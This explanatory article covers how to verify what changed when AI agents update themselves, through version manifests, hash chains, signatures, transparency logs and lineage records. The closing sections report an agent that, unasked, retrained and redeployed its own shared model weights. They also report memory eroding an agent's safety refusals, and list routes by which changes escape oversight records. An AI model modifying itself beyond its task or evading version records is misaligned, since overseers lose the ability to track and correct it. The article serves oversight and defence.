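# Verifying What Changed When an AI Agent Updates Itself: Version Records, Ancestry and Capability Claims

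## What an agent is made of and how it updates itself

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files, calling other programs and keeping notes from one task to the next. At first, people wrote and changed all of that software. Researchers have since built agents that rewrite parts of it themselves. By 2026, some agents in everyday use did this too, and a few models altered their own learned parameters. A *self-update* is a lasting change to an agent's software or learned parameters that the agent itself proposes or carries out.

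When an agent changes itself, perhaps several times in a night, there may be nobody who knows what changed, whereas a company that releases ordinary software usually has somebody who does. Anyone who relies on the agent then needs to know which version is running, what it descends from and what it can do. A *version* is one fixed state of all the parts that determine the agent's behaviour, and its *lineage* is the chain of parent and child versions that leads to it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An operator can know exactly which files are running but have little idea what they are capable of, and a tester can measure an agent's skill without learning where it came from.

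### The parts, and which of them can change alone

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and $\Sigma_t$ is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. The pair excludes anything the agent holds only during a task, such as the conversation so far. Under this definition, an agent that works out a trick during a task has updated itself if it saves the trick to a file it will load in later tasks, but not if it loses the trick when the task ends.

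Most researchers now call the surrounding software the *harness*. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) defines it as the entire source code that runs the agent, including the system prompt and the tools. Memory is better counted separately, because it can outlive the code. That leaves six parts to keep track of:

- the weights
- the system prompt, which is standing text that the software puts in front of every conversation
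- tool code, meaning the programs the model can call, such as a file editor
- skills, which are routines or instructions that the agent keeps for reuse
- memory, the notes and records that carry over between tasks
- serving settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words (the "temperature") and how many tokens, or word fragments, the model may write before a cut-off

Five of these can change while the rest stay the same. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters wrote new values into its own weights, and its score on 490 unseen maths problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8% with the same prompt and settings. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the source code of a deployed agent and then replaces the running program with the new version. The users' sessions, memory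 and credentials are stored separately, so they remain available to the new program.

Skills are the exception, because Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a saved update that may be stored in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, the control logic or even the weights. Adding a skill therefore always changes one of those parts, and a record that covers only a folder named "skills" can miss it.

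An agent's parts can change separately, but their effects depend on each other, so the model's name is a poor guide to what the agent can do. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that when the same model runs in different production harnesses, its typical failures depend on the harness, and the tokens it uses per solved task can differ tenfold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present a self-improving coding agent of the same name. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with identical weights, the agent solved 19.0% of a set of programming tasks with its original harness and 59.5% with its evolved one.

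An agent's behaviour does not always reveal which part of it changed. Fan and colleagues barred their model from edits that only rescale a whole block of weights, because such an edit would act like a change of temperature. The two could look much the same to someone who sees only the model's answers.

### Why some changes are harder to govern

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts what can change in a long-running agent into five layers. Three of them (pretraining, alignment training and later weight modification) end up in the same weights and differ in who made the change and when. Tool code has no layer of its own, which is odd because many systems rewrite it.

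| Layer | What it holds | Visibility of a change | What a reviewer can do | Illustrative load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | General competence | Only through behaviour | Evaluate from outside | 0.07 |
| 2. Post-training alignment | Trained defaults and refusals | Only through behaviour | Run safety evaluations | 0.08 |
| 3. Self-narrative | Character files, role prompts | High | Compare, approve, revert | 0.02 |
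| 4. Memory | Stored experience and what the agent retrieves from it | Medium | Inspect the contents | 0.61 |
| 5. Weight modification | Fine-tuning that the agent's own behaviour helps bring about | Very low | Save checkpoints, test behaviour | 0.90 |

Tallam's claim is that a layer becomes harder to govern when it changes fast, when it strongly affects what the agent does next, when a change is hard to undo and when it is hard to see. The last column puts this into a formula:

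$$g = \frac{\mu \, c \, (1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate of change, $c$ the effect on later behaviour, $r$ reversibility and $o$ observability, each on a scale from 0 to 1, while $\varepsilon$ is a small constant (0.05) that keeps the fraction finite. Memory, for instance, scores $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.65 / 0.60$, or about 0.61. The self-narrative changes fastest but scores lowest, because anyone can read the file and restore an earlier version. Tallam chose these inputs by hand to illustrate the idea, so the ranking matters more than the exact scores, though it too depends on the system.

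In a small experiment, Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its behavior. He replaced a cautious self-description with a decisive one and let the agent build up memory while users kept asking for speed and fewer caveats. Then he restored the cautious text and left the memory in place. Another model scored the agent's decisiveness on a seven-point scale over five tasks. The original agent averaged 2.0, the edited agent 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4, so by this measure 68% of the shift remained.

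The experiment is limited to one model family and five hand-written tasks. It also lacks a condition in which the agent keeps its cautious description and receives the same requests for speed, so one can't tell how much of the leftover shift came from the edited description and how much from users asking for short answers. Either way, restoring one file does not restore the earlier version if the memory has changed since.

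### One turn of a self-update loop

Most self-updating agents depend on a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The *selection set* is the group of tasks whose scores decide which changes survive. A *held-out set* is a group of tasks that nobody uses to propose or select changes. It is needed because a search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that happen to suit the tasks it searched on, so scores on those tasks can overstate how well the agent handles new ones.

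Shah and Kathrotia describe the general loop in four stages: diagnose failures, propose edits, validate them, and deploy the result. In its run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the Darwin Gödel Machine implements these stages as follows.

1. Run tasks. The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its weights frozen, plus two tools: a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Every agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates get a further 140.
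2. Choose a parent. The program draws an agent from an archive of earlier versions, giving each a weight of $\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$, where $\alpha$ is its score and $n$ the number of its working children. An agent at 50% with no children has weight 0.5, and one at 20% has about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children the two are roughly level, so the search keeps returning to neglected branches.
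3. Read the failures. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It picks one improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
4. Make the change. The parent agent carries out the request on its own code. The result is a child.
5. Score the child on the benchmark, as in the first step.
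6. Keep or discard. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent.

The *proposer*, the model that writes candidate changes, is in effect two models here, because o1 suggests changes and Claude implements them. Since o1 is given the private tests, it could cheat by including the answers in a proposal. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

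After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The agents' changes to themselves included an editor that could replace single passages and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them. About half of the agents generated could still edit code. The lenient rule for keeping children seems to have helped, because the best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored below their parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the score reached only 23.0%.

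The 50% score comes from tasks that also guided the search. Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, is a better test because it played no part in the SWE-bench run. The evolved agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original, so a good part of the gain was general. Scores can also be plainly wrong. In a side experiment, one variant was wrongly scored as successful based on its tool-use logs.

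The archive is also a lineage, with every surviving version linked to its parent. Some later systems use ancestry to guide the search. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of its descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, or the step that turns failures into requests. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last step editable but kept parent selection and scoring fixed in its main experiments. Once an agent can edit a part that used to be fixed, a checker has to record that part for every version.

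### Text, code, weights, and the demand for proof

Editing prompts and skills changes what the model reads. These edits are easy to inspect, but they work only so far as the model follows them, and Cai and colleagues argue that they have less effect as instructions accumulate. Source code runs whether or not the model attends to it, but a code edit can break the agent outright, as happened with about half the children of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

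Code-editing systems also differ in what writes the next version. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best version so far always does, judged by a combination of benchmark score, cost and running time. The agent's accuracy on 50 SWE-bench tasks fell to 27% at version 13 and was 53% at version 14. Because the best version may not be the latest, version numbers alone don't show which version is the parent of another. MOSS works from failures in real user sessions instead of a benchmark. It replays them against the candidate, waits for the user's consent before swapping it in, and rolls back if the new program fails a health check.

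Weight edits leave the least readable record of what changed. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own training examples and update instructions, and ordinary fine-tuning then changed the weights. An auditor could read those examples, but Fan and colleagues used no training. Their model ran code that wrote new numbers into its weights, tested the result on practice problems and could undo the edit, as it did in five of its first eight sessions. The session log records the model's reasoning, but the edited file contains only numbers. If an agent replaces its own weights without logging the change, an auditor has only that file.

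All of these systems accept a change because it did well in a test. The Gödel machine, from which the Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name, has a much stricter requirement, which is proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that holds a formal description of its own hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a measure of success, called utility. The program searches for proofs and may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Since leaving the code alone includes the option of finding something better later, an accepted rewrite is the best available relative to the starting assumptions.

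The drawback is that the machine must ignore even real improvements if it can't prove them. For a modern agent, that would be nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a new testing tool may help one model and confuse another, and there is no way to prove which it will do. Dropping the proof requirement made self-improvement practical, but it also meant that outsiders no longer had a proof they could check line by line if they accepted its assumptions. To check a benchmark score, somebody has to repeat the measurement.

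### Hashes, signatures and who gets to look

Two tools from cryptography help with the first two questions. The first is a *hash*, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two copies of a 50-gigabyte weight file are identical, but not whether a difference between them matters.

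A *digital signature* ties a file or statement to the holder of a secret key. The holder signs with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly those bytes. A valid signature does not guarantee that the statement is true, because an operator can sign a list of hashes for one version and run another.

How far these tools reach depends on who is asking.

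| | Operator with all the files | Customer who sees only behaviour | Auditor who sees what the operator supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is running? | Can hash every part and compare | Can compare today's answers with last month's | Can check the files supplied, but needs other evidence that they are the ones in use |
| What does it descend from? | Can read the archive, if every change went through it | Can look for resemblance to known models | Can check the record for consistency, but may not notice an omission |
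| What can it do? | Can test any saved version | Can test whatever answers that day | Can run the tests that time and access allow |

The operator's column shows more access than many real operators have. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on models they reached through the providers' APIs. They could keep every line of harness code and every parent link, but they had only a customer's access to the models and so had no weight file to hash.

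A customer may not be able to tell when a provider changes how a model behaves. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted an announcement in which Anthropic said it would limit the effectiveness of its model Fable 5 on certain requests. It would do this by modifying the prompt, by steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state as it runs) or by light fine-tuning, without switching to a different model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison described these as silent interventions, and Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. If the policy had stayed in force, a customer could have received altered answers under the same model name, and ordinary spot checks would probably have missed something so rare.

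Auditors sit in between, and their access varies widely. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an inquiry into an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. For the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI made no further redactions that were important to the conclusions. That is more than most outsiders get. The statement tells readers something about what OpenAI removed from the report, but it doesn't cover records that the investigators never saw.

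## Keeping a version record that can be checked

Auditors investigating an incident depend on records that the operator made before it. If the operator can rewrite those records undetected, they are no more reliable than the operator's word. Hashes and signatures can make rewriting detectable if someone the operator doesn't control keeps a copy of a few short strings.

### From one hash to a chain of versions

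The operator starts by hashing every part that determines the agent's behaviour and writing the hashes into a list, called a *manifest*. The manifest is also a file, so it has a hash of its own, and that one string stands for the whole version. When the agent updates itself, the operator writes a new manifest that includes the hash of the parent's manifest. If version $n$ has parts with hashes $h_{n,1}$ to $h_{n,k}$, then the hash of its manifest is

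$$m_n = H(h_{n,1}, \dots, h_{n,k}, m_{n-1})$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $m_{n-1}$ is the hash of the parent's manifest. The operator then signs each manifest.

Suppose an agent rewrites its system prompt overnight and adds a tool that runs tests. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters. SHA-256, the common procedure for making real ones, produces hashes of 64 characters.

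| Line in the manifest | Version 1 | Version 2 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9e41 | 9e41 | No |
| System prompt | 3b90 | c7d2 | Yes |
| Tool: file editor | 58fa | 58fa | No |
| Tool: test runner | (absent) | a016 | New |
| Skills | d43c | d43c | No |
| Memory | 770b | 770b | No |
| Serving settings | 1ec5 | 1ec5 | No |
| Parent manifest | none | 61d8 | Yes |
| Hash of the whole manifest | 61d8 | b35e | Yes |

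Anyone comparing the two manifests can see that the prompt changed and a tool was added. (In practice the memory would probably have changed too.) The hashes don't show what the new prompt says, so the operator has to keep the files as well.

A month later, somebody edits the stored copy of version 1's prompt to remove an embarrassing instruction. The file's hash is no longer 3b90, so it doesn't match the manifest. If the forger updates the manifest to match, the manifest's own hash changes from 61d8 to, say, 0f27, but version 2's manifest still lists 61d8 as its parent. The forger would have to rewrite version 2 and every later version, and would need the signing key to do it.

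The chain also keeps rollbacks visible. If version 3 undoes both changes, all its parts match those of version 1, but its parent is b35e, so its manifest has a new hash. A checker can tell that the agent changed and then returned to an earlier state.

*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for documents and analyses that agents produce in stages. The identity of each result is a hash of the step's specification, its inputs and the identities of all the results it depends on. An agent merged from two earlier versions would likewise need an identity computed from both parents. The paper's hash function needs no special cryptographic strength because it is used to decide which steps to run again. A version record needs a cryptographically strong hash function because it has to resist forgery.

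### Giving the log to somebody else

Signatures stop a forger who lacks the key, but the operator has the key and can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. A private list of hashes doesn't solve this. Rong He (2026) published a dated hash for every version of an analysis plan in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, and noted that the list documents the order of the versions but is not an independent registry.

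A *transparency log* is such a registry. A separate service can add entries to this public list but cannot remove them unnoticed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for these logs called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the document in June 2026. It is listed as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track.

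For an agent, registration would work like this:

1. The operator signs a statement about the new version. It can contain the manifest or, if the contents are sensitive, only a hash.
2. The log service checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting entries.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone with the service's public key can check it offline.

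The receipt can be short because the log usually stores its entries as a tree of hashes. The service hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Birkholz and colleagues give an example of a log with eight entries, where the receipt contains three hashes. To check it, the holder hashes the entry, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the service's signed root. For a log with a million entries, the receipt would need only about twenty hashes.

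In the example above, the hash 61d8 would have entered the log on the night the operator made version 1. If the operator later produced a consistent, freshly signed history beginning with 0f27, the old receipt would show that the history was false. The service could try to help the operator by showing different logs to different people, which cryptographers call equivocation. Under the design, the service must not do this, and auditors can catch it by comparing their receipts with the log.

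Some weaknesses remain. Log entries may not appear in the order the operator signed them, so a receipt shows that a version existed by a certain time but not when it began running. If someone steals the service's key, the service may roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. The most serious weakness is that an operator can register some versions and leave others out. Birkholz and colleagues advise users not to accept statements that have no receipt from a log they trust. A customer following that advice would refuse to use an unregistered version if they could tell it was running.

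### What the software supply-chain schemes add

A manifest lists what is in a version. *Provenance* is evidence of where each component came from and how it was made. The software industry has several schemes for recording provenance, and the most detailed is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of graded requirements. The current version, 1.2, was released in November 2025 and added a "Source track" that covers how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025; SLSA, *Tracks*). The table combines the requirements from SLSA's *Source* and *Build* pages.

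| Level | Build track: making the package | Source track: changing the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists but is trivial to forge | A version control system stores each revision |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | History is continuous and immutable, and each revision has its own provenance |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps the signing secret away from the build steps | The system continuously enforces the organisation's stated rules |
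| 4 | (no such level) | Two trusted people must agree to every change |

A self-updating agent could probably reach the third Source level if all its edits passed through a well-controlled repository. The fourth is harder because it requires review by trusted people, and SLSA counts only humans as trusted people. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from this review, such as a program that updates software dependencies, but only if the robot's identity and codebase "cannot be unilaterally influenced". An agent that rewrites its own harness and installs the result does not meet this condition. It would meet it only if somebody else had to approve its changes, so its changes would still need review.

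From the second level up, the main line of development can move only to a revision that descends from the current one, so an agent has to record a rollback as a new revision instead of moving a pointer back. An archive search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which keeps returning to old versions to try something else, would need a separate branch for each attempt.

SLSA also allows an organisation to delete material when privacy law or another legal duty requires it. Operators of agents will face such requirements, because agents' memories often contain personal data. In Git, the most widely used version control system, removing a revision changes the identifier of every later one. If a manifest holds only hashes, the operator can delete an old memory file and leave the chain intact, but nobody can then inspect what was in that version's memory.

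Other schemes cover parts of the job. In-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps in making software, including who carried out a step and its inputs and outputs. Sigstore lets developers sign files using short-lived certificates tied to a login, so they don't have to protect a key for years. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has applied Sigstore to model files. A *bill of materials* lists the components of a piece of software, and two of the main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models. Birkholz and colleagues name in-toto, SLSA, CycloneDX and SPDX as formats that a SCITT log can carry, so an operator could combine these schemes. The log service doesn't have to check whether the contents are true.

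Sharif (2026) argues in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that these pieces leave gaps. OpenSSF's signatures cover model files in storage but not the model's answers, while the two bill-of-materials formats describe a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before, running from the training data through the weights and their deployment to each answer. For large models, the signer would hash each layer of the weights separately and combine the hashes in a tree. That would suit self-updating agents, because a checker could see which layers an edit had changed.

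Sharif's document is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit and that the IETF has not endorsed. It was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Its sample deployment record has fields for the model, the weight hash and the hardware, but none for a system prompt, tools or memory. So the chain could stay the same from one version to the next if an agent changes mainly by rewriting its harness.

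### Records designed for agents that update themselves

*Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) describes a common update procedure for five kinds of component: prompts, agents (meaning their decision logic), tools, environments and memory. Each component has a name, a version history and a marker showing whether the system may edit it. An update begins as a candidate that doesn't change the active version, and the system commits it as a new version only if it passes an assessment.

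In one case, the system needed to process a spreadsheet. It created a tool to read the file and checked the returned data before registering the tool as version 1.0.0. It could not edit the built-in agent, which was marked as frozen, so it created a new agent to add up the figures. Finally, it revised a prompt to make checking the answer a separate step from giving it. A reader of the version history can follow all three changes.

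For a rollback to work, the active configuration, the version record and the components that use it must all return to the same version, so reloading an old file is not enough. Tasks already under way may keep using the old version after a commit, so the newest version in the registry is not always the one running. The published cases show successful updates, and none tests recovery from a faulty one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the registry itself is trustworthy, and point out that a version string does not guarantee an immutable snapshot. Somebody could change the code and keep the label "Version 1.0.0".

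*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 system that archives the exact bytes of each version and rejects different content under a version number already in use. A candidate may still become active before anyone has tested whether it works, so its presence in the archive does not show that it was approved. The acting agent also judges its own revisions.

*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, July 2026) divides a personal agent into three parts: a "body" of code, prompts, tools, skills and tests; a private state that includes its memories and passwords; and an external model that the owner can replace. The paper's agent, Enoch, makes each change in an isolated copy of the body, runs the tests and submits the result for review. A person decides whether to merge it. If the updated agent later fails a health check, Enoch restores the previous revision.

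A companion program, Genesis, creates new agents from existing ones. It records the exact revision of the parent, copies the declared files, gives the child a new identity and runs the inherited tests. It saves the child's first revision only if the tests pass. It then stores that revision's hash in a second revision, since a file can't contain the hash of the revision it belongs to.

Enoch's own ancestry, which runs from Lucy through Adam and Seth, is harder to check because those three bodies are private and the line is older than the format that records exact parent revisions. Zhao and Zhao also acknowledge that the task, evolution and lineage records, which explain the changes, are "not tamper-evident", unlike the code history, which Git's hashes protect.

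Human approval at least makes someone accountable for each version. Zhao and Zhao did not measure how much work the reviews take, which matters because an agent might propose dozens of changes in a night. A person also can't review a weight edit by reading it.

Under the definition of a version used here, *Autogenesis* and *Code Is the Body* both leave out too much. Each treats the model as something external or fixed, so if a provider changes the model behind an API, the agent's version stays the same. Neither counts a new memory as a new version. *Autogenesis* records changes to the rules for storing and retrieving memories, but not the memories that accumulate under those rules. In Tallam's experiment, most of the shift in behaviour remained after the original prompt was restored and only the memory still differed, but these version histories would show a complete rollback.

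### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs could reconstruct

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers released logs from six runs, which Rong He analysed in October 2026. They cover the full system, a variant in which the initial agent made every edit, and a variant without an archive, each on two benchmarks. For every agent, He recovered the parent, the failure or goal that prompted the change, the text of the proposal and the results on individual tasks. These records are enough to reconstruct the family tree and investigate what each change did, but anyone using them must still trust the people who released the logs.

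The gaps are mostly in the measurements. One of the six runs is only partly available, with 20 attempts. Some evaluations on the Polyglot benchmark are incomplete. Excluding them left He with 145 changes to study, while counting them as failures gave 228. The system also evaluated each agent only once, so the difference between a parent's score and its child's reflects luck as well as the edit. On SWE-bench, children in the main run scored 1.1 percentage points above their parents on average. By He's estimate, repeating an evaluation could by itself shift such a difference by around 3 points, so the logs can't show whether a typical single edit helped.

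The recorded reasons for the changes can be tested. When the system used a failed task to prompt a change, it picked the task at random from the parent's failures. If seeing that failure shaped the edit, the child should fix it more often than it fixes the parent's other failures. Of the 145 changes, 12 (8.3%) fixed the failure that prompted them, where 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The repair rate for the other failures was 11.6%, and chance could explain the gap. By He's estimate, the test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points.

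The changes may still have been useful. Proposals were supposed to apply to more than one task, and an edit that helps with every failure equally would show no special effect on the one that prompted it. For instance, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The log accurately records what prompted each change, but a reader can learn very little from that about what the change fixed.

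A recorded reason can also be false even when it is signed and nobody meant to deceive. In a separate experiment, He gave a small model a faulty instruction to write counts as words, when the marking scheme expected digits. The model then had to diagnose the resulting failures and revise its instructions. In 6 of 12 cases, it wrote that it had failed to follow the rule, when it had followed it and answered "five" instead of "5". None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

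### What a valid record leaves open

If every hash, signature and receipt is valid, a checker knows which key signed the listed bytes and that they have not changed since registration. Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement, so the contents may still be false.

A hash chain also cannot reveal a line missing from the manifest. If the operator leaves out memory, versions 1 and 2 will both pass every check, however much the memory has changed. A fixed template helps if it has a line for each kind of part and the operator must write "none" where the agent has no such part. Leaving something out then requires signing a false statement. A checker can also rebuild the agent using only the listed files. A missing tool will probably break the rebuilt agent, but it may run well without its memories. Changes that never reach the record are a larger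 problem, because there may be nothing to compare.

A version record also doesn't show how good each version is. A typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The log entry for the new version would have the same form if the edit had fixed 6 and broken 7. A version can even inherit a fault from its parent when the lineage is intact and every signature is valid.

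### Who should hold the signing key

All of this assumes that the agent can't sign its own history. If the signing key is on the machine where the agent edits its own harness, the agent can alter a version and sign the altered manifest. Zhao and Zhao concede that the component that carries out Enoch's edits has broader file access than a production system should allow. The edit markers in *Autogenesis* specify which components the update manager may change, but they are not operating-system permissions, so a program with disk access could still overwrite a "frozen" file.

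If the agent can access the signing key, the operator could also avoid responsibility after an incident by blaming the agent for any inconvenient signature, and nobody could show otherwise.

At the third Build level of SLSA, the platform keeps the signing secret out of reach of user-defined build steps, because a user could otherwise forge the provenance. A self-editing harness is in the same position as those build steps, so the signing key should belong to a separate service. The agent should be able to ask this service to register a version, but not to change the service's code or files.

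That service must read the files and compute the hashes itself. If it signs whatever manifest the agent submits, the agent can get a false manifest signed without access to the key. The agent may have its own key for marking changes as its work, so long as checkers don't treat that signature as evidence of what is running. A human reviewer should use a separate key, so that approval of a change stays distinct from the service's signed record of the bytes it read.

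Shorter-lived keys limit the damage if one is stolen. In Sharif's proposal, the root key is stored in a dedicated hardware device and lasts for years, the keys that sign models last for months, and the keys that sign answers last for days or weeks. A service that signs several versions a night could also use short-lived keys and keep the root key offline.

Moving the signing key to a separate service protects the record from the agent but not from the operator, who runs the service and can still sign a manifest for a version that isn't running. A log kept by a third party would stop the operator from changing that manifest later. Detecting a false manifest when it is signed requires evidence from the running machine, such as measurements signed by its hardware.

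## Changes made outside the record

A signature on an entry in a version record shows that the entry is the one somebody signed, but it can't reveal a change that nobody recorded. A record has *integrity* if nobody has altered its entries since making them, and it is *complete* if it has an entry for every change. A checker can test integrity with only the record, the receipts and some public keys, but testing completeness requires knowing what happened outside the record.

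Suppose an agent changes seven times in a week and the operator registers only five of the resulting versions. Each manifest gives the last registered version as its parent, so the chain has no visible gap. Numbering the versions doesn't help, because the operator can number them one to five. An unregistered change that is still in place when the operator makes the next manifest appears there as part of a later update, but a change the agent has undone by then doesn't appear in the record at all.

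Financial auditors face the same difference. To check that the debts in a company's books are real, they start from the books and look for the matching invoices. To find debts that the company left out, they have to start from other evidence, such as the payments it made after the end of the year.

An *off-platform change* is one made where the party that keeps or checks the version record cannot observe it. In Tallam's notation, $x_t$ is the agent's full state at time $t$, and an overseer sees only $O(x_t)$, which may include some files, some logs and the agent's behaviour. The total drift between two times is the sum of the changes in every layer of the agent, while the observable drift is only the difference in $O(x)$. If $O$ does not capture the changes, the observable drift can stay at zero while the total drift keeps growing.

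A record is guaranteed to be complete only if every change passes through the service that keeps it. Agents can bypass such a service in many ways, most of which involve no intent to hide anything.

### Five routes around the record

**Local fine-tuning.** Anyone who has a model's weights can train them further on their own machines. MetaClaw, a framework from researchers at four US universities, automates this for personal agents. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* reports that MetaClaw turns failed tasks into rules, which it adds directly to the system prompt, and updates the weights while the user is away. It finds idle time by checking the user's sleeping hours, keyboard and mouse activity, and Google Calendar, so it can train during a meeting.

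MetaClaw trains with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them. If the software stores those numbers in a separate file, the hash of the main weight file never changes. A manifest that lists only that hash under "weights" would then match every night, whatever the agent had learned.

**Memory that builds up in use.** An agent can add to its memory after every task, and these additions can have large effects even though most operators would not think of each note as a new version. MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns* reports that researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Princeton and four other institutions found that a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% once it drew on its own memory. The share of attacks that succeeded rose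 from 0.6% to 20.6%, so about a quarter of the requests made to the agent with memory were neither refused nor successful. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as orders raised the refusal rate somewhat, but not to its original level.

The operator could hash the agent's memory after every task. That would make the record complete, but it would add perhaps hundreds of versions a day, and a reviewer who read all the notes still wouldn't know which of them had weakened the agent's refusals.

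**Remote skills and tools.** An agent often loads a skill from a web address or calls a tool on somebody else's server. If the manifest contains only a hash of the address, the content can change after approval without changing the hash. An operator can fix this for a skill by saving a copy, hashing it and refusing to load anything else. This is harder for a tool on another company's server, because the operator can hash the server's description of the tool, but the code behind that description can change at any time.

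When a provider replaces a model, neither the operator nor the auditor can inspect the change, because neither can see the weights. The hidden safeguards that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 and then dropped, which Willison criticised, would have worked this way. Anthropic expected them to affect mainly fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations could have kept perfect records of their own files and still missed the change.

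**A copy developed elsewhere.** Somebody can copy an agent to another machine, work on it for a month and install the result. The manifest then shows one correctly signed step from parent to child, though there may have been fifty, with failed tests and unknown training data along the way. The size of a change doesn't show how important it is. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

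### An agent that retrained its own model

In these examples, a person or a scheduled program usually starts the process, but an agent can also start it unasked during ordinary work. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which this happened. The paper is from Irregular, a lab that tests AI systems for security risks.

In the experiment, one copy of an open-weights model powered a coding agent, and another copy powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same weights file. Organisations that host their own models may well use this setup, because running one capable model is cheaper than running several.

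The application translated plain requests into a query language called kelp. A user could ask, for instance, for a new table column containing each rating minus 1.09, and the application had to write the kelp to create it. Irregular had invented kelp, so the model could not have learned it in its original training. The model scored 0% on a held-out set of kelp queries, so any later success had to come from something the agent did.

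TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as one of Alibaba's Qwen family and gives the agent's instructions. The agent was told that users kept reporting wrong answers to kelp queries, that it should make sure the assistant handled them, and that it had full shell access, which let it run any command. The instructions contained nothing about training, weights or deployment. The agent could reach the application's code, evaluation tools, training software, the weights and the means of deploying a new model.

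The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, so it fine-tuned the model and replaced the old weights with the new ones. This changed the application, as intended, but it also changed the model that would power every later instance of the coding agent.

Agents did not always do this, and Irregular found that the choice depended strongly on the model's capability and environment. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, so proposing a new model and deploying it should be counted separately. Deployment is likely to become more common as models improve.

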